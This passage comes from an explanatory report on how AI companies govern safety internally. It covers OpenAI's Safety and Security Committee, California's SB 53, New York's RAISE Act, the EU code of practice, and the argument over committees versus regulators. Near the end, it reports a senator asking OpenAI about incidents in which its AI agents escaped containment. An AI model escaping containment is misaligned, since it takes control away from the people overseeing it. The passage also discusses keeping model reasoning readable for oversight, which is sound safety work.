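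Publishing a halt can reveal a model's weakness to attackers or its existence to rivals. Members might also hesitate to order a short delay if every delay made headlines. Publishing each decision after a fixed interval, such as 90 days, would reduce these problems, but it would give the committee no public support during the dispute.

### What the law requires

Few of these remedies are legal requirements. Four sets of rules affect internal oversight at leading AI companies:

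| Rules | What they require of internal oversight | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that describes internal governance practices, and an anonymous channel for safety staff whose reports go to officers and directors every quarter | Any oversight committee, independent members or power to halt |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar published framework | The same, and whistleblower protections like California's |
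| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A board or similar body responsible for overseeing severe risks, and someone to check that risk management works and report to it | Quorums, vacancies, recusals and who should sit on the body |
| OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general | A committee that can halt releases, a chair from outside the commercial board, and resources for the nonprofit | The committee's size, quorum and alternates, and every other company |

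SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It forbids them to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The quarterly reports it requires for directors are a rare legal channel that doesn't depend on executives' goodwill. At OpenAI, these reports would presumably go to the commercial board, and the SSC's chair would receive them through his right to that board's information.

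The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including breaking the developer's own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI promised less in the narrower framework it wrote for legal compliance. For example, the older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input.

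The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

The European code comes closest to requiring internal audit, but it is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories can choose how to organise the checks. Signatories also promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, though they set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. The law behind the code is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but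 it can't stop a company from using the model internally in California.

The attorneys general have the most detailed promises to enforce, but the public can't see how well they enforce them. In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", including the promise that directors would consider only the mission in safety decisions.

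### Who should be able to say no?

People who accept most of these remedies still disagree about whether a company's own committee should have the final word.

One reason to rely on a well-built internal committee is that its members can read secrets that a company would fight to keep from a regulator. They can also act within days, and they can order a halt because they have doubts, whereas an official usually has to show that the company broke a rule. Legislators can't write a rule for every new danger, but the SSC can respond to one that OpenAI's thresholds don't cover.

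OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on the company to give it information and obey its decisions. OpenAI's board found in 2023 that a formal right has little effect when staff and investors refuse to accept its use. Schuett favours internal audit, but calls it an "obvious first step" that might not be enough. However good the committee is, it can't stop Google or Anthropic from releasing a similar model the following month.

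That last problem is the main reason to look for control outside the company. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and colleagues called for coordination across the industry to keep models' reasoning readable, because a company that gave up a more efficient but less readable design would lose ground to rivals that used it. OpenAI's charter contains a more drastic, still untested promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) before OpenAI does, and to help it instead.

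Regulators can bind every company at once, but they can lose members, as America's merit and privacy boards did. An AI regulator would also face much stronger lobbying than those boards and need experts whom companies can pay far more. Agreements between companies avoid some of these problems, but someone has to check that each company complies, and competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

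Officials and legislators can also ask a company embarrassing questions without having the power to stop or delay a release. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) gave OpenAI two weeks to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

Because regulators have weaknesses, it is better to have both a committee and a regulator. Suppose a committee stops 53% of dangerous releases, as in the six-step example, and a regulator independently stops 30%. Together they would stop 67%. The gain would be smaller if both relied on the same company report, which is another reason to give evaluators' findings to the regulator as well as the committee.

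A different objection is that a few unelected people shouldn't hold such power. Five directors could delay a model that would help researchers cure a disease, and the people waiting for the cure couldn't vote them out. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. AI researchers also have no special authority to decide how much risk such benefits are worth.

Abolishing the committee, however, would leave the decision to a chief executive, who is just as unelected and has more to gain from a release. The committee's power is also limited, since it can delay a model but can't decide to build one. The objection to unelected decision-makers is stronger when the company and its committee set the acceptable level of risk. A legislature could set that level and leave the committee to judge whether a particular model meets it, but neither California nor New York has done so.
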